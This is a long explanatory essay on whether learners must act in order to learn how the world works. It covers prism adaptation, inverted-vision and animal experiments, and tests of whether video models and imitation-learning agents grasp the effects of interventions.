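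*Baby steps* (de Klerk, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) came closer to isolating contingency. The researchers held infants who could not yet walk over a slow treadmill, which made them step. Ten infants saw live video of their own legs, and another ten saw a recording of somebody else's. A skirt kept both groups from looking down at their legs. Both groups stepped and saw stepping, but only the first group saw steps that matched their own. The researchers then measured activity in the infants' sensorimotor cortex as they watched other infants step.

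The group that had seen its own legs did not show more activity overall, but within it, infants whose steps had coincided more closely with what they saw showed more activity. De Klerk and colleagues take this as support for learning by association. But how closely the two coincided depended on how often an infant looked at the screen while stepping, so the result may again partly reflect attention.

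### People born without arms

In 2016, Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza studied people born with absent or severely shortened arms, who had never been able to make the hand movements they saw others make. Many researchers believed that people understand an action by silently rehearsing it with the parts of the brain that would produce it. If so, people who had never had hands should be worse at perceiving what others do with theirs.

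Across eight experiments, the participants recognised, anticipated and remembered arm and hand actions as efficiently as people with typical arms, though with some variation between individuals. People tend to judge that a moving arm has gone slightly further than it has, unless the further position would be awkward for a real arm. The participants showed the same pattern, although they could not have learned the limits of an arm by moving one.

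The study strongly supports the view that observation can be enough to learn how other people's bodies move. It does not show that a person could learn to see without moving, because the participants had always moved their heads, eyes and the rest of their bodies. It also did not test whether they could control an arm if they were suddenly given one. By watching others, they could learn how arms usually move, but not which of their own motor commands would move an arm in a particular way.

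### Separating movement, attention and information

An experiment with the motorised cart could separate these influences without raising an animal in the dark. Researchers would assign infants who cannot yet crawl to one of four groups. The first group, the drivers, would steer the cart with the joystick. Each infant in the second group would ride in an identical cart without a joystick, repeating one driver's journey and facing the same way. The third group would take the same journeys with a joystick that did nothing. The fourth would sit still and watch a film of a journey. For half of each group, toys would appear along the route to hold the infants' attention, and a camera would record where they looked.

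Drivers and riders would see the same scenes and feel the same turns, so if they were equally attentive, a lasting difference between them would support the view that a learner must act. If attentive riders did as well as drivers, observing while being moved would be enough, and comparing them with the group watching the film would show whether the body has to move at all. If infants with the dead joystick did worse than riders with no joystick, the harm would come from learning that their actions have no effect, which may be what happened to the kittens and the mice.

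The tests would have to cover several abilities. To test whether an infant sees depth, researchers would check whether it stretches out its arms towards the shallow side. To test whether it uses vision to judge its own stability, they would measure its response to the moving room and its heart rate over the deep side. A final test would, for the first time, give every infant a working joystick and measure how quickly it learned to steer towards a toy. If the need for self-produced movement depends on what the data can determine, attentive riders should match the drivers on the earlier tests but start behind them on this one, because riding without a joystick gives them no information about what it does.

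## What corrects a distorted sense in an adult?

Experiments on adults can show what makes a person revise a model that used to be right. A prism gives its wearer a calibration error of a known size, and experimenters can then control whether the wearer moves and what information the wearer gets. Because adults have already spent years moving and looking around, these experiments cannot show whether a newborn must move to learn to see.

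### Watching one's own hand

In 1958 Held and Hein asked people to mark on paper where they saw the four corners of a square. People saw the square in a mirror that hid the marking hand, so they never learned whether they had missed. They then looked at the hand through a prism for three minutes while it lay still, the experimenter moved it from side to side, or they moved it themselves. Afterwards they marked the corners again without the prism. Only people who had moved their own hand shifted their marks significantly, by about a third of the prism's displacement.

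The design ruled out learning from missed targets. Someone who sees their pencil miss a corner can aim further to the left next time, but these people had no target to miss while looking through the prism. Held concluded that they had adapted by linking the commands they sent to the arm with the sight of it moving.

In a later experiment, people strained against a swivel that forced their arm along an arc whatever they did. Their pointing did not change significantly, so Held argued that effort does not help unless it is related to what the person sees. The psychologist Ian Howard replied that useless straining might distract people from how their arm felt. Howard also thought merely watching a hand was weak training. In his experience, people who reached for a target and saw their hand only at the end of each reach corrected the whole displacement after about ten hits.

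### Aftereffects

After the prism comes off, people make errors in the opposite direction, called aftereffects. These show that they were not just following a rule such as "aim 11 degrees to the left of what you see", which they could have stopped using when they took off the spectacles. Aftereffects surprise them because adaptation changed the mapping between sight and movement that they use without thinking.

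The two kinds of correction can work against each other. In 2006 Pietro Mazzoni and John Krakauer had people move a cursor whose path a computer rotated by 45 degrees, and told them to cancel the rotation by aiming at a neighbouring target. This worked immediately, but over time people began to miss, because an automatic correction built up on top of the deliberate one. They were hitting the target when the automatic correction began, so missing it cannot have been the cause. A better explanation is that the cursor did not go where they had aimed.

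Aftereffects also fade when people sit quietly in the dark, as Charles Hamilton and Joseph Bossom found in 1964. The old mapping can therefore return without movement or visual feedback, perhaps because a lifetime of practice has made it much stronger than the new one.

It is less clear which part of the mapping changes. Charles Harris found that practice with one hand did not improve pointing with the other, and that people who had adapted pointed to one side when asked to point straight ahead. He inferred that they had come to feel their arm where they saw it. Howard objected that Harris's task gave people no reason to change anything except the arm. He had people put a finger straight ahead of them in the dark, glance to the side, and look back to where they thought the finger was. He then turned on the lights so they could see their error through a 12-degree prism. After twenty attempts,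 the correction carried over to the other hand, which suggests that this training had changed how they controlled their eyes.

Harris thought his participants compensated for the prism's distortion of their sight by distorting their sense of where their arm was. If he was right, they could point accurately while being wrong about the arm's position, so accurate pointing is weak evidence that someone has found the source of an error.

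### Walking and riding

Held and Bossom extended the prism experiments to whole-body movement in 1961. People who walked around wearing prisms corrected their sense of which way was straight ahead, but people pushed in a wheelchair did not. When Held and Mikaelian then let the riders propel the chair themselves, still only the walkers adapted to the 11-degree shift.

This last result complicates the view that a learner must act. The riders started and controlled their movement, and what they saw depended on what they did. Held and Mikaelian concluded that the feedback must come from the behaviour that is to change, in this case walking. Bermejo and colleagues suggest that steering a wheelchair is a new skill for people who normally walk. They predict that such riders would adapt eventually, and that experienced wheelchair users would adapt sooner.

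Howard raised the simpler possibility that the riders had too little information. If they could see the chair and the walls together, they could steer by sight without discovering the shift, and if they could not see the chair, they would not see where it hit the wall. When Sidney Weinstein and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment in a corridor in 1964, passive riders adapted as much as walkers. Mack later found the same for prisms that tilt the view.

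Walking speed can also become mismatched with the speed at which the surroundings appear to pass. Bermejo and colleagues describe a study in which people walked on a treadmill while a tractor towed it, so that the ground went past faster or slower than it normally would at their walking pace. The walkers recalibrated in response to the relation between their steps and the passing scene, rather than to either one alone.

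### Correction without self-produced movement

In 1965, Howard, Brian Craske and William Templeton published the most direct evidence against Held. Twenty people sat still and looked through mirrors that shifted the view 2 inches to the left. A rod with small lights along it came towards them from 14 inches away. It looked as if it would pass to the left of the mouth, but it hit them on the lips. After twenty touches, their pointing with a hidden hand had moved an average of 0.64 inches towards the targets' true position, about a third of the displacement.

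In another session at least a week apart, the same people watched the rod stop just short of their lips, and their pointing changed by only 0.06 inches, which was not significant. They saw almost the same thing in both sessions, so the touch must have made the difference. They did not choose or move anything, and nothing they saw depended on their actions. Observation alone had partly corrected a calibration error, but only when it included touch as well as sight.

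Howard also tested a passive arm. He strapped the forearms of sixteen people into a cradle turned by a motor, while they wore prisms that shifted their view by 13 degrees. The motor moved the hidden arm until each person judged that it was pointing at a target. Howard then drew back a screen to show where it was actually pointing. After about sixteen trials, he asked them to point using their own muscles. Their pointing had shifted by 3.6 degrees, again about a third of the displacement.

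Howard told participants to keep their arm limp but did not check their muscles. Participants also decided where the motor should stop, so the experiment removed self-produced movement but left them some control. In the final test, they might have kept correcting deliberately, but their pointing differed clearly from their last training trials, which suggests that most had stopped.

Looking at one's own motionless body may be enough as well. In 1963 Hans Wallach and colleagues found some adaptation after people looked at their feet through prisms for ten minutes. Weinstein's group reported complete adaptation to a 7-degree prism after the same time. *An analysis of variables affecting acquisition and decay of adaptation*, a thesis with 18 treatment groups, found smaller shifts. Participants corrected 9 to 20% of the displacement in their pointing and 15 to 27% in purely visual judgements,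 with no significant differences between the kinds of exposure.

Part of the effect of watching one's feet may come from eye position rather than from any mismatch. A prism makes people turn their eyes to one side, and after a while that direction feels more like straight ahead. This may be why people's pointing errors fell by 40% over ten days in a much earlier prism study by Margaret Wooster, even though she gave them no information about their accuracy. The rod experiment is stronger evidence because the same sideways shift was present when the rod stopped short.

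Held accepted some of this. In 1964 he and Mikaelian wrote that passive conditions could produce adaptation but, as far as anyone knew, not full and exact correction. This is much weaker than claiming that self-produced movement is necessary for adaptation.

### Straight lines that look curved

Prisms can make straight lines look slightly curved. In 1963 Held and Janet Rekosh used this distortion to separate the effect of movement from anything else the wearer might notice. Wearers could have noticed the curve in a room full of straight edges just by looking, so the experimenters surrounded them with randomly scattered spots. A random pattern still looks random through a prism, but its spots move differently as the wearer walks. After taking off the prisms, people who had walked around saw straight lines as curved. This aftereffect was much smaller in people who had ridden the same route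 on a cart.

The riders had nearly the same information about how the spots moved, so Gibson's view that passive movement should be enough predicts that they would have adapted too.

But Held and Rekosh's result may not be reliable. Gyr, Willey and Henry (1979), in *Motor-sensory feedback and geometry of visual space*, repeated part of the experiment and found no effect. They argued that Held and Rekosh should have placed the thick edge of the prism at the top or bottom instead of at the side, but when they tried both arrangements, neither produced the effect. They suggested further tests of the prism's orientation and of how much attention the task demands. They also suggested that researchers might need to re-examine the evidence that movement affects perception at all.

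The journal published the paper with comments from other researchers, including Wallach's *Three functions of motor-sensory feedback in object perception* (1979). If feedback from movement has several functions, failing to find one of them does not rule out the others. The failed replication therefore weakens the case that self-produced movement affects how people see curves, but it is weak evidence about pointing, where several laboratories had found adaptation.

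### Living with an upside-down view

The psychologist George Stratton tested a much larger distortion on himself in the 1890s. For a week he wore lenses that turned one eye's view upside down and swapped left and right, and he covered his eyes at night. At first he reached with the wrong hand and could write only by ignoring what he saw. By the fourth day, his hands often went straight to the soap when he washed. He wrote that sight and touch agreed much more convincingly when he was busy with something than when he sat and watched.

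Sachse, Beermann and colleagues (2017), in *The world is upside down*, report that Stratton had moments of upright vision towards the end of his experiment, and that everything seemed topsy-turvy again when he took the lenses off. They also describe Theodor Erismann and Ivo Kohler's experiments on the question in Innsbruck, which lasted weeks and sometimes months. Erismann wore prism spectacles for three weeks in 1933. On one day he saw walls turn into rhombuses and cups into ellipses, yet he described his relation to the world as "constant and secure".

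People in Innsbruck who wore goggles that turned everything over eventually skied and rode bicycles with them on. Kohler found that they had to learn each skill from scratch. Someone who had discovered how the goggles changed their vision, and could apply this to every movement, should not have needed to start again each time.

The Innsbruck studies also produced reports that the world came to look upright after about a week. In 1999 David Linden and colleagues tested this claim on four people, three of whom were co-authors. For six to ten days, one wore prisms that rotated the view by 180 degrees and the others wore a mirror that turned it upside down. By the third day they could walk without a stick, and later they cycled and found their way through a crowded department store. But copying small models made of building bricks still took them twice as long on the last day as it had before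 the experiment.

None of the four wearers said that the world looked upright. To check these reports, Linden and colleagues showed them shaded discs that look like bumps or hollows depending on which side is brighter. People usually assume that light comes from above, so a bump looks like a hollow when the disc is turned upside down. Three of the wearers kept answering as expected from an inverted image. The fourth gave mixed answers from the fifth day, with about three-quarters matching normal vision. Brain scans of three of the wearers also showed that the map of the visual field in the early visual areas had not flipped.

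Recovered behaviour therefore doesn't prove that the view looks normal again. The sample was tiny and the wearers knew what the study was about, but their evidence goes against a famous claim, even though their success at cycling might have encouraged them to repeat it. They also readjusted easily when they took the goggles off, with only about half an hour of dizziness. Perhaps they had learned a second set of skills without losing the old one.

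Whether the world looks upright may also matter little for the accuracy of a world model. Howard imagined a world containing only objects that look the same either way up, such as cubes and spheres. Someone wearing inverting goggles there would still have to learn which way to reach, but would have no reason to say anything was upside down.

### Newts, frogs and chicks that went on missing

Some animals do not learn from their misses. In the 1940s the neurobiologist Roger Sperry rotated the eyes of newts and frogs by 180 degrees in their sockets. When he held food above a frog, it struck downwards, and it continued to make such errors for as long as he kept it. The frog made each strike itself and could see the result, but this was not enough to correct its aim. When Sperry also cut the optic nerve, its fibres grew back to their original destinations in the brain, and the frogs still struck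 in the wrong direction.

Eckhard Hess reported a similar failure in chicks in 1956. He hatched them in darkness and fitted them with hoods containing prisms that shifted the view 7 degrees to one side. He let them peck at a brass nail set in soft clay, which recorded their aim. At first their pecks scattered widely around a point to one side of the nail. A few days later the pecks clustered much more tightly, but still around the same wrong point.

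Hess's finding may not hold for all chicks. In 1968 P. J. Rossi reported that newly hatched chicks did adapt to a sideways shift and showed an aftereffect. The difference may lie in how long the chicks wore the prisms or what they had to do. Pecking can fail to correct the error, but chicks may still be able to correct it under other conditions. Sperry's result is harder to attribute to time or task, because a frog that can't catch food has a strong reason to change.

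### Barn owls

Eric Knudsen's experiments with barn owls show that an error signal can correct a distorted sense if the nervous system is able to use it. A barn owl locates a sound partly by the tiny difference in when it reaches each ear. Knudsen and Phyllis Knudsen plugged one ear of young owls, which made them misjudge where sounds came from. After the plug was removed, owls that could see corrected their errors within weeks, but owls whose eyes were covered did not. Owls wearing prisms that shifted their view adjusted their hearing to match.

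In this last case, the owls changed a sense that could have given them the right answer to match one that was wrong. Comparing two senses can reveal that they disagree, but not which one to trust.

Adult owls adjusted very little when they wore a strong prism from the start. In 2002, Brie Linkenhoker and Knudsen reported that the map of sound directions in owls' brains changed much more when the shift increased in small steps, from about 6 degrees to 23. Owls that had once learned in steps could also learn again with the strong prism alone. One likely explanation is that after a small shift, the sight and sound of the same object still activate neighbouring parts of the brain's maps, so the owl can connect them. After a large shift, those parts may be too far apart, which may be why a bigger error does not always produce a bigger correction.

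An owl's behavior also affects how much its hearing adjusts. In 2005 Joseph Bergan, Knudsen and colleagues fitted two groups of adult owls with prisms for ten weeks. They fed one group dead mice and made the other hunt live ones. The hunters' maps of sound directions shifted five times as far on average, although the two groups' lives differed for only a short period each day.

This is good evidence that some kinds of activity speed up correction, but it does not isolate the effect of movement. The owls given dead mice could move too. The owls that hunted live mice also had a target they could both see and hear, a strong reason to pay attention, and a miss whenever they misjudged its position. A fair test of movement would need a third group that saw and heard live mice, and received food when the mice appeared, but could not attack them.

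### A camera that writes on the skin

Sensory substitution uses one sense to replace another. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues described a chair with 400 small vibrators in its back, which turned a television camera's picture into a pattern on the sitter's skin. Blind people learned to recognise objects with it. Those who pointed the camera themselves came to feel that the objects were in front of them, while those who could not move it reported only a pattern on their back. Many later writers have taken this to show that the user must control the camera.

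A well-known incident suggests that people using the device do not always need to be moving the camera themselves to perceive an object in front of them. When somebody else zoomed the camera in on an object without warning, an experienced user leaned back as if to avoid it. The change on his skin was exafference, meaning that his own movement had not caused it, but he still treated it as something approaching from the front. He may have needed to move the camera himself when he was first learning to do this.

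People who lose control of the device usually also lose the regular relation between movement and sensation, so the comparison doesn't clearly show which loss affects learning. Froese and Ortiz-Garin found the same problem in the experiment with uncoupled mice. To avoid it, another study linked two people's styluses so that the passive person's hand followed the active person's and both felt the same virtual shape. The active participants were slightly better at recognising four kinds of shape, but the difference was not significant. Control brought no clear advantage in Froese and Ortiz-Garin's own paired study either.

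In ordinary vision, by contrast, the command to the muscles can influence how an adult interprets what they see. Bermejo and colleagues describe work by Mark Wexler on moving patterns that people could see in more than one way. People often saw the same pattern differently depending on whether they moved their own head, an experimenter moved it, or they moved themselves in a wheelchair. But they were using knowledge they already had, and the results don't show where that knowledge came from.

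### Movement or an error signal?

These explanations overlap. In Held's theory, someone who moves their hand behind a prism receives an error signal even without a target to miss, because the hand does not appear where they predicted. Howard's participants received an error signal without moving, when a rod that seemed about to pass them hit their lips. The question is whether an error that involves the person's own movement command corrects the distorted sense more than an equally clear error that does not.

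A 2017 experiment by Ryan Morehead and colleagues shows that an error signal can change people's mapping even when they cannot influence the error. Participants reached towards a target while a cursor moved at a fixed angle to one side of it, whatever direction their hand took. They knew this and had been told to ignore the cursor. Their hands still drifted the other way, further and further from the target, and they showed an aftereffect. But they were still moving, so the experiment does not show how much a passive arm would have learned.

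The error also doesn't have to involve the felt position of the limb. In 2006 Pierre-Michel Bernier and colleagues reported that a patient who had lost the sense of where her limbs were could still adapt her reaches when the researchers distorted what she saw. She could compare sight with her motor commands, whereas the people in the rod experiment could compare it only with touch.

The missing experiment would compare two people who experience the same errors. One would look through a prism and reach for targets with a hidden hand, seeing it only briefly at the end of each reach. A motor would move the other person's arm along the same path, and that person would see the hand in the same place for the same length of time. Before seeing the hand, both would guess how far it was from the target, to keep them equally attentive. The experimenters would use electrodes to check that the passive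 arm was limp. They would have to continue until neither person was improving, because Held's remaining claim is that passive correction remains incomplete.

The final test should have people move their own arms in some trials and have the motor move them in others. Passive training might correct the felt position of the arm but leave the old motor commands unchanged, so a test of active pointing alone could miss what the person had learned. If the two people had equally large aftereffects in both tests, the error signal would account for the correction, and movement would matter only as a way of producing that signal. If the active person had a larger aftereffect even when the motor moved both people's arms, self-produced movement would be adding something beyond the error signal. A difference that appeared only in active pointing would mean that each person had corrected the part of the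 mapping that their training had tested.

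## Do video models know what would happen if something were changed?

An adult looking through a prism can learn from a touch or a missed reach that the prism shifts what they see. A video model gets no such correction, because its only error signal in training is the difference between its prediction and the recording. But researchers can test a model more directly than they can test a kitten or a person, by giving it two versions of a scene that differ in one detail and checking whether its predictions differ as physics requires.

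### Learning by filling in a film

Engineers usually train these models by hiding part of a video, having a neural network predict the missing part, and adjusting the network to reduce its error. Some networks predict pixels, including details that nobody could foresee, such as the flicker of leaves. V-JEPA, a video model from Meta in the same family as LeJEPA, predicts an internal description instead. An encoder, f, turns the visible part of the clip, v, into a list of numbers. A predictor, p, uses this list to estimate the numbers that a slowly updated copy of the encoder, f̄, gives for the hidden part, u. Training reduces

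| p(f(v)) − f̄(u) |

where the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. The encoder learns along with the predictor, so it can leave unpredictable details out of its description.

Engineers often train video-generating networks by blending a clip with random noise and having the network recover the original, usually with the help of a caption, a starting image or a recorded action. To make a new video, the network starts from pure noise, so one caption can produce many videos.

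### A small error in the wrong place

Both methods typically average the error over the whole clip, which can lead a model to neglect small but important parts of the picture. Suppose a robot's gripper is about to close on a cup, and the picture consists of 1,000 patches. The wall and table fill 990 of them, with an error of 0.05 on each, and the gripper and cup fill the other 10, with an error of 1 on each. The average error is (990 × 0.05 + 10 × 1) / 1,000 = 0.0595. Predicting the gripper and cup perfectly would lower this by 0.01, but reducing the background error to 0.03 would lower it by almost 0.02. A model can therefore improve its score for a long time without learning what the gripper does to the cup.

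Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAER*, propose a remedy for models that receive recorded actions. During training, they run the model on the same noisy clip twice, once with the action and once without. They give more weight to errors in the patches where the two predictions differ most, because the action seems to matter most there. The weights always average 1, so the method only shifts emphasis between parts of the picture. If the two predictions differed 20 times as much on the gripper and cup as elsewhere, those patches' share of the total error would rise from 17% to 80%.

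To test the method, Fang and colleagues trained pairs of models with the same starting network, data and schedule, differing only in how errors were weighted during training. The reweighted model had the higher overall score in all four tasks. In two sets of simulated robot tasks, the score rose from 57.7 to 61.8 in one and from 62.4 to 63.1 in the other.

The training objective therefore affects what a model learns from the same recordings, but the results don't clearly show that these models learned more about actions. Scores for following instructions rose only from 0.552 to 0.562 in one set of robot tasks and fell from 0.693 to 0.686 in the other. The method is also sensitive to its settings. When Fang and colleagues tried five alternative settings on two tasks, nine of the ten results were worse than ordinary training.

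Reweighting also cannot correct a confounding error. In the world where a hidden circuit lights the lamp whenever the coin lands heads, a button press still helps predict the lamp, so the method would give the lamp more weight even though the button has no effect on it. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they measure how much a prediction depends on the action, not the result of an intervention.

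### Impossible events

Developmental psychologists study what infants expect by showing them possible and impossible versions of an event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and either comes out or vanishes. Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues adapted this test for V-JEPA in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025). They gave the model the first frames of a clip, had it predict the description of the frames that followed, and measured its surprise by the prediction error. The model passed if its error was larger for the impossible clip, so guessing would score 50%.

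V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of computer-generated scenes. On two other collections, it scored 66% (GRASP) and 62% (InfLevel). A model that predicted pixels and two language models that accept video did little better than untrained networks. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of tutorial videos scored above 70% on every property the researchers tested with IntPhys. These results suggest that a learner can discover from video alone that objects persist and keep their shape.

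V-JEPA was much weaker on contact between objects. On GRASP, it did not significantly outperform untrained networks at detecting impossible collisions or solid objects passing through one another. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such contacts may be too rare in the training videos, or too fast for the frame rate. They also suggest that an agent may have to handle objects to learn how they interact. V-JEPA takes no actions as input, so their experiment could not test this.

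The high score on IntPhys may also overstate what V-JEPA learned. A vanishing object produces a pattern of motion that ordinary film never contains, so the prediction error could rise even if the model had learned nothing about objects. In a conference abstract, *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026) tried to separate the two explanations by mirroring clips left to right, turning them upside down and reversing them in time. Mirroring leaves the physics intact, but turning a clip upside down makes objects fall upwards. On GRASP, upside-down and reversed clips raised V-JEPA's prediction error and mirrored clips did not, as expected if the model had learned about gravity and momentum. On IntPhys, only the mirrored clips raised it.

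Video models scored much lower on IntPhys2, a harder test that adds moving cameras and more natural shadows and obstructions. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by three young children. The model scored 50% on IntPhys2, while people score 96%. Garrido and colleagues' network, trained on 128 hours of tutorials, scored 54%, and a larger V-JEPA model trained on over a million hours of video scored 52%, so more video evidently did not solve the problem for these models.

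Su and colleagues suggest adding records of how the child moved, but they did not test whether this helps. Their result cannot show that movement was what the model lacked, because the model's data differed from a child's experience in other ways too. At twelve waking hours a day, 472 hours is less than six weeks of one child's experience, and a child also has touch and two eyes.

None of these tests changes anything in a scene and checks what follows, so they cannot show whether a model predicts the effects of interventions.

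### Removing a domino

*A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-source video generators on interventions. The test, CausalCascade, uses 50 simulated scenes in which one event sets off the next, such as a ball rolling down a ramp into a row of dominoes. Each model received the first frame and a written description of the scene, and generated a video of what followed. The researchers compared this video with the simulation.

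One measure is spatial overlap, the area where both videos show movement divided by the area where at least one does. The models averaged 0.194, about what two equally large areas would score if they shared a third of their area. When the movement also had to occur at the right time, the average fell to 0.043, about the score for sharing a twelfth. The best model scored 0.312 for place alone and 0.080 for place and time together.

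Describing the whole chain of events to the models helped them produce the right events but improved the movement much less. Their average score on questions about the events rose from 0.193 to 0.325, while the timed overlap, which measures movement, rose only to 0.067. It was still only 0.104 after allowing for videos that ran too early, too late or at an uneven speed.

To test interventions, Li and colleagues removed an object, moved it, or changed its size or mass, and simulated the scene again. They gave the models 225 pairs of original and altered scenes. Suppose the fifth of ten dominoes is removed and the gap is too wide for the fourth to reach the sixth. The first four should still fall, but the last five should stay up. The Effect measure compares the movements that the change stopped or started in the simulations with those it stopped or started in the generated videos. The Preserve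 measure checks whether movement that the change should not affect, such as the fall of the first four dominoes, appears in both generated videos.

The models scored low on Effect for all four kinds of change, and the best Preserve scores were only about 0.25 to 0.30. Some pairs of videos were nearly identical when the change should have made them differ, and others differed in the wrong way.

The highest realistic value for these scores is below 1, because some scenes contain a Galton board, on which balls bounce down through rows of pegs. A ball's path can depend on differences too small to see in the first frame, so even someone who knew the physics perfectly could not predict it from that frame. It would be fairer to compare the scores with the overlap between two simulations whose starting positions differ by an amount too small to see.

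Li and colleagues also identified the first error in each of 90 generated videos. In 84.4% of the videos, the first error was that an expected event did not happen or that the scene became inconsistent, for example because an object vanished or changed shape. Only 15.6% first went wrong in the order of events, the causal links between them or the final outcome.

### Changing one detail in the prompt

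In *What-If World* (2026), Cai, Song and colleagues tested nine models in May 2026, five of them commercial. They took real images from driving and robot recordings and wrote 319 pairs of prompts, with the two prompts in each pair differing in one physical detail. In one pair, a grey van drives alongside the car carrying the camera. The car accelerates aggressively under one prompt and brakes hard under the other. Neither prompt mentions which vehicle ends up ahead, so the model has to work that out.

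A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged each pair of videos on four points: whether the two actions differed as the prompts required, whether the movement was physically sound, whether the background stayed the same, and whether the outcomes differed in the right way. It agreed with human judges 82% of the time, almost as often as the humans agreed with one another.

xAI's Grok Imagine had the highest average over the four checks, 51.7%, just ahead of Google's Veo 3.1 at 50.9%. The commercial models averaged 43.1% and the four open-source models 27.8%. These averages are generous, because a model could pass the background check by generating the same video twice. On the outcome check alone, Grok Imagine passed 45.1% of pairs, and the open-source models passed between 10.7% and 17.2%.

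The models did best when the change had an obvious visible effect. They produced the right difference in outcome for 40.4% of changes in force or degree, such as gentle versus hard braking, but for only 14.2% of changes in how slippery a surface was and 7.4% of changes in an object's mass, the lowest rate. Cai and colleagues suggest that the models respond to visual cues more than to hidden physical properties.

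### Actions, objectives or rendering

Many of these failures have little to do with the model having learned without acting. If a domino melts into the table, the model has failed to show a solid object keeping its shape, even though ordinary film shows this all the time. The early failures in CausalCascade are therefore weak evidence about whether observation can teach the effects of interventions. Some failures are harder to interpret. If a seesaw with a heavy block on one end stays level, the model may not have learned what weight does, or it may have learned this but failed to show it in the video.

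Cai and colleagues' results suggest that poor individual videos explain much of the low paired score. The nine models produced 2,871 pairs of videos, but only 314 pairs passed every check on each video separately. Of those 314, 8.3% failed the check on outcomes. Cai and colleagues emphasise these failures because a planner that relied on the videos would have no warning that anything was wrong. But the failures are rare, which suggests that when a model makes two sound videos, they usually differ as they should. This may be partly because the pairs that passed involved easier changes.

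Poor rendering does not fully explain why models fail the outcome check. Grok Imagine, Veo 3.1 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 all scored about 69% when the judge assessed each video separately, but Seedance 2.0 passed the outcome check on 32.0% of pairs, compared with about 45% for the other two. Between versions 1.5 and 2.0, Seedance's score on individual videos rose by 16.8 percentage points, while its outcome score rose by 6.0. The models differ in too many ways for these comparisons to show what causes the gaps.

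Missing information about actions could explain some of the difficulty with mass. If friction is negligible, a block's acceleration is the force on it divided by its mass, so a 1 kg block pushed with 2 newtons moves the same way as a 2 kg block pushed with 4. Without a record of the forces, a viewer can't tell from film which block is heavier. Film of a collision can still reveal relative masses. If one ball slows by 1 metre per second as it makes another speed up by 2, the first ball is twice as heavy.

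Prompts introduce another problem, because a model trained on captioned video learns which scenes go with which words. If cars in the training videos mostly brake hard when something is in front of them, a model given the words "brakes hard" may add an obstacle to an empty road. That would be a good prediction of what a video with that caption contains, but braking would not make an obstacle appear, and sharper images would not correct the error.

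Cai and colleagues say that finding the causes would require controlled experiments on training. Researchers could film a simulated arm pushing blocks with random force, so that no hidden cause affects both the push and its result. They could then train four copies of the same network on that film, two with a record of the forces and two without. In each pair, one copy would use the ordinary average error and the other would give more weight to errors on the blocks.

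The test would remove a block or replace one with a heavier block of a different colour, so that researchers could include networks without an action input. They would check the blocks' predicted positions in both the network's internal description and its video. They would also use the same random noise for the original and altered scenes, as *Twin Rollouts* (2026) proposes, to avoid mistaking chance differences for effects of the change.

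If the blocks' positions were right in the internal description but wrong in the video, the error would come from rendering. If giving the blocks extra weight corrected their positions, the model had previously given them too little. If only the networks with the record of forces predicted the positions correctly, the film had lacked information about actions. None of these results would show that a network must choose the pushes itself, because the arm's pushes are random and every network only receives recordings.

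## Can an agent learn from recordings of others acting?

A recording that includes the force of each push can teach a network what pushes do. But once an agent trained on such recordings starts to act, its own choices affect what it sees, which creates a further difficulty. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers described three ways agents that had learned from recordings failed once they started acting. Later work has reduced all three problems, though often by letting someone act rather than relying on recordings alone.

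### Braking because the brake light is on

An agent can copy what a demonstrator does without learning the reasons for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical network that learns to drive from video taken inside a car. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The driver brakes for pedestrians, but the network may learn to brake when the light is on.

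Suppose the film has 1,000 frames, the driver brakes five times for 20 frames each, and the brake light follows the pedal by one frame. A network that brakes exactly when the light is on is wrong on the first frame of each braking and the first frame after it, which is ten errors, or 99% accuracy. But when the network drives the car, the light is off at the start and comes on only if the network brakes, so the network never brakes.

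De Haan and colleagues produced this problem in five simulated tasks by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the network's input. In the video game Pong, for example, they displayed that action as a number on the screen. The network given this extra information predicted the demonstrator's moves in new recordings better than a network without it, but scored fewer points when it played.

In a 2019 study, Wang and colleagues trained two networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One network also received the car's recent path, and it predicted recorded driving with less error than the other (0.834 compared with 0.989). When the networks drove, however, it needed more than twice as many interventions and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other network, though the number of collisions varied widely.

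In the brake-light example, the film contains the information the network needs, because on the first frame of each braking the pedestrian is in view and the light is off. Those five first frames have little influence on the training score, so the mistake is largely a neglect error. The mistake is also about the driver's reasons for braking, so the network might still predict correctly what braking does to the car.

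De Haan and colleagues corrected the mistake by letting the agent act. They trained a network that could ignore any chosen set of its inputs, ran it with different sets, and favoured the inputs that went with high rewards. A simulated hopping robot had 14 inputs, and so 16,384 possible sets. The method needed only tens of trials because it estimates the value of each input separately instead of testing every set.

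Later methods needed less interaction. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a way to stop a network from copying the previous action, and it requires no access to the environment during training. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, intervene only by choosing the state in which a run begins. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never discards an input that influences the demonstrator.

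### A yoked player of video games

Held and Hein's kitten carousel inspired an experiment with much better-matched learners. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of networks on 57 Atari video games. In each pair, the active network played, and both networks learned from the resulting data, in the same batches and order. The passive network played only in tests, where it generally did much worse than the active one.

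Each network learned to estimate how many points would follow each move, and usually chose the move with the highest estimate. Suppose moving left is worth 10 points and moving right is worth 2, but a network's estimate for moving right is 12. If the active network makes this mistake, it moves right, scores badly and lowers its estimate. If the passive network makes it, the estimate stays too high, because the active network usually moves left and the data contain little about moving right. The passive network then moves right when the researchers test it. Halfway through training, the two networks preferred different moves in more than 75% of positions, on average.

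Extra training on the same data made the passive network worse, so its poor play was not simply due to too little training. In another version of the experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues copied a trained network. The original went on playing without learning, and the copy learned from recordings of that play. The copy started as a good player and the recordings showed the way it already played, but it rapidly got worse in all but the easiest games.

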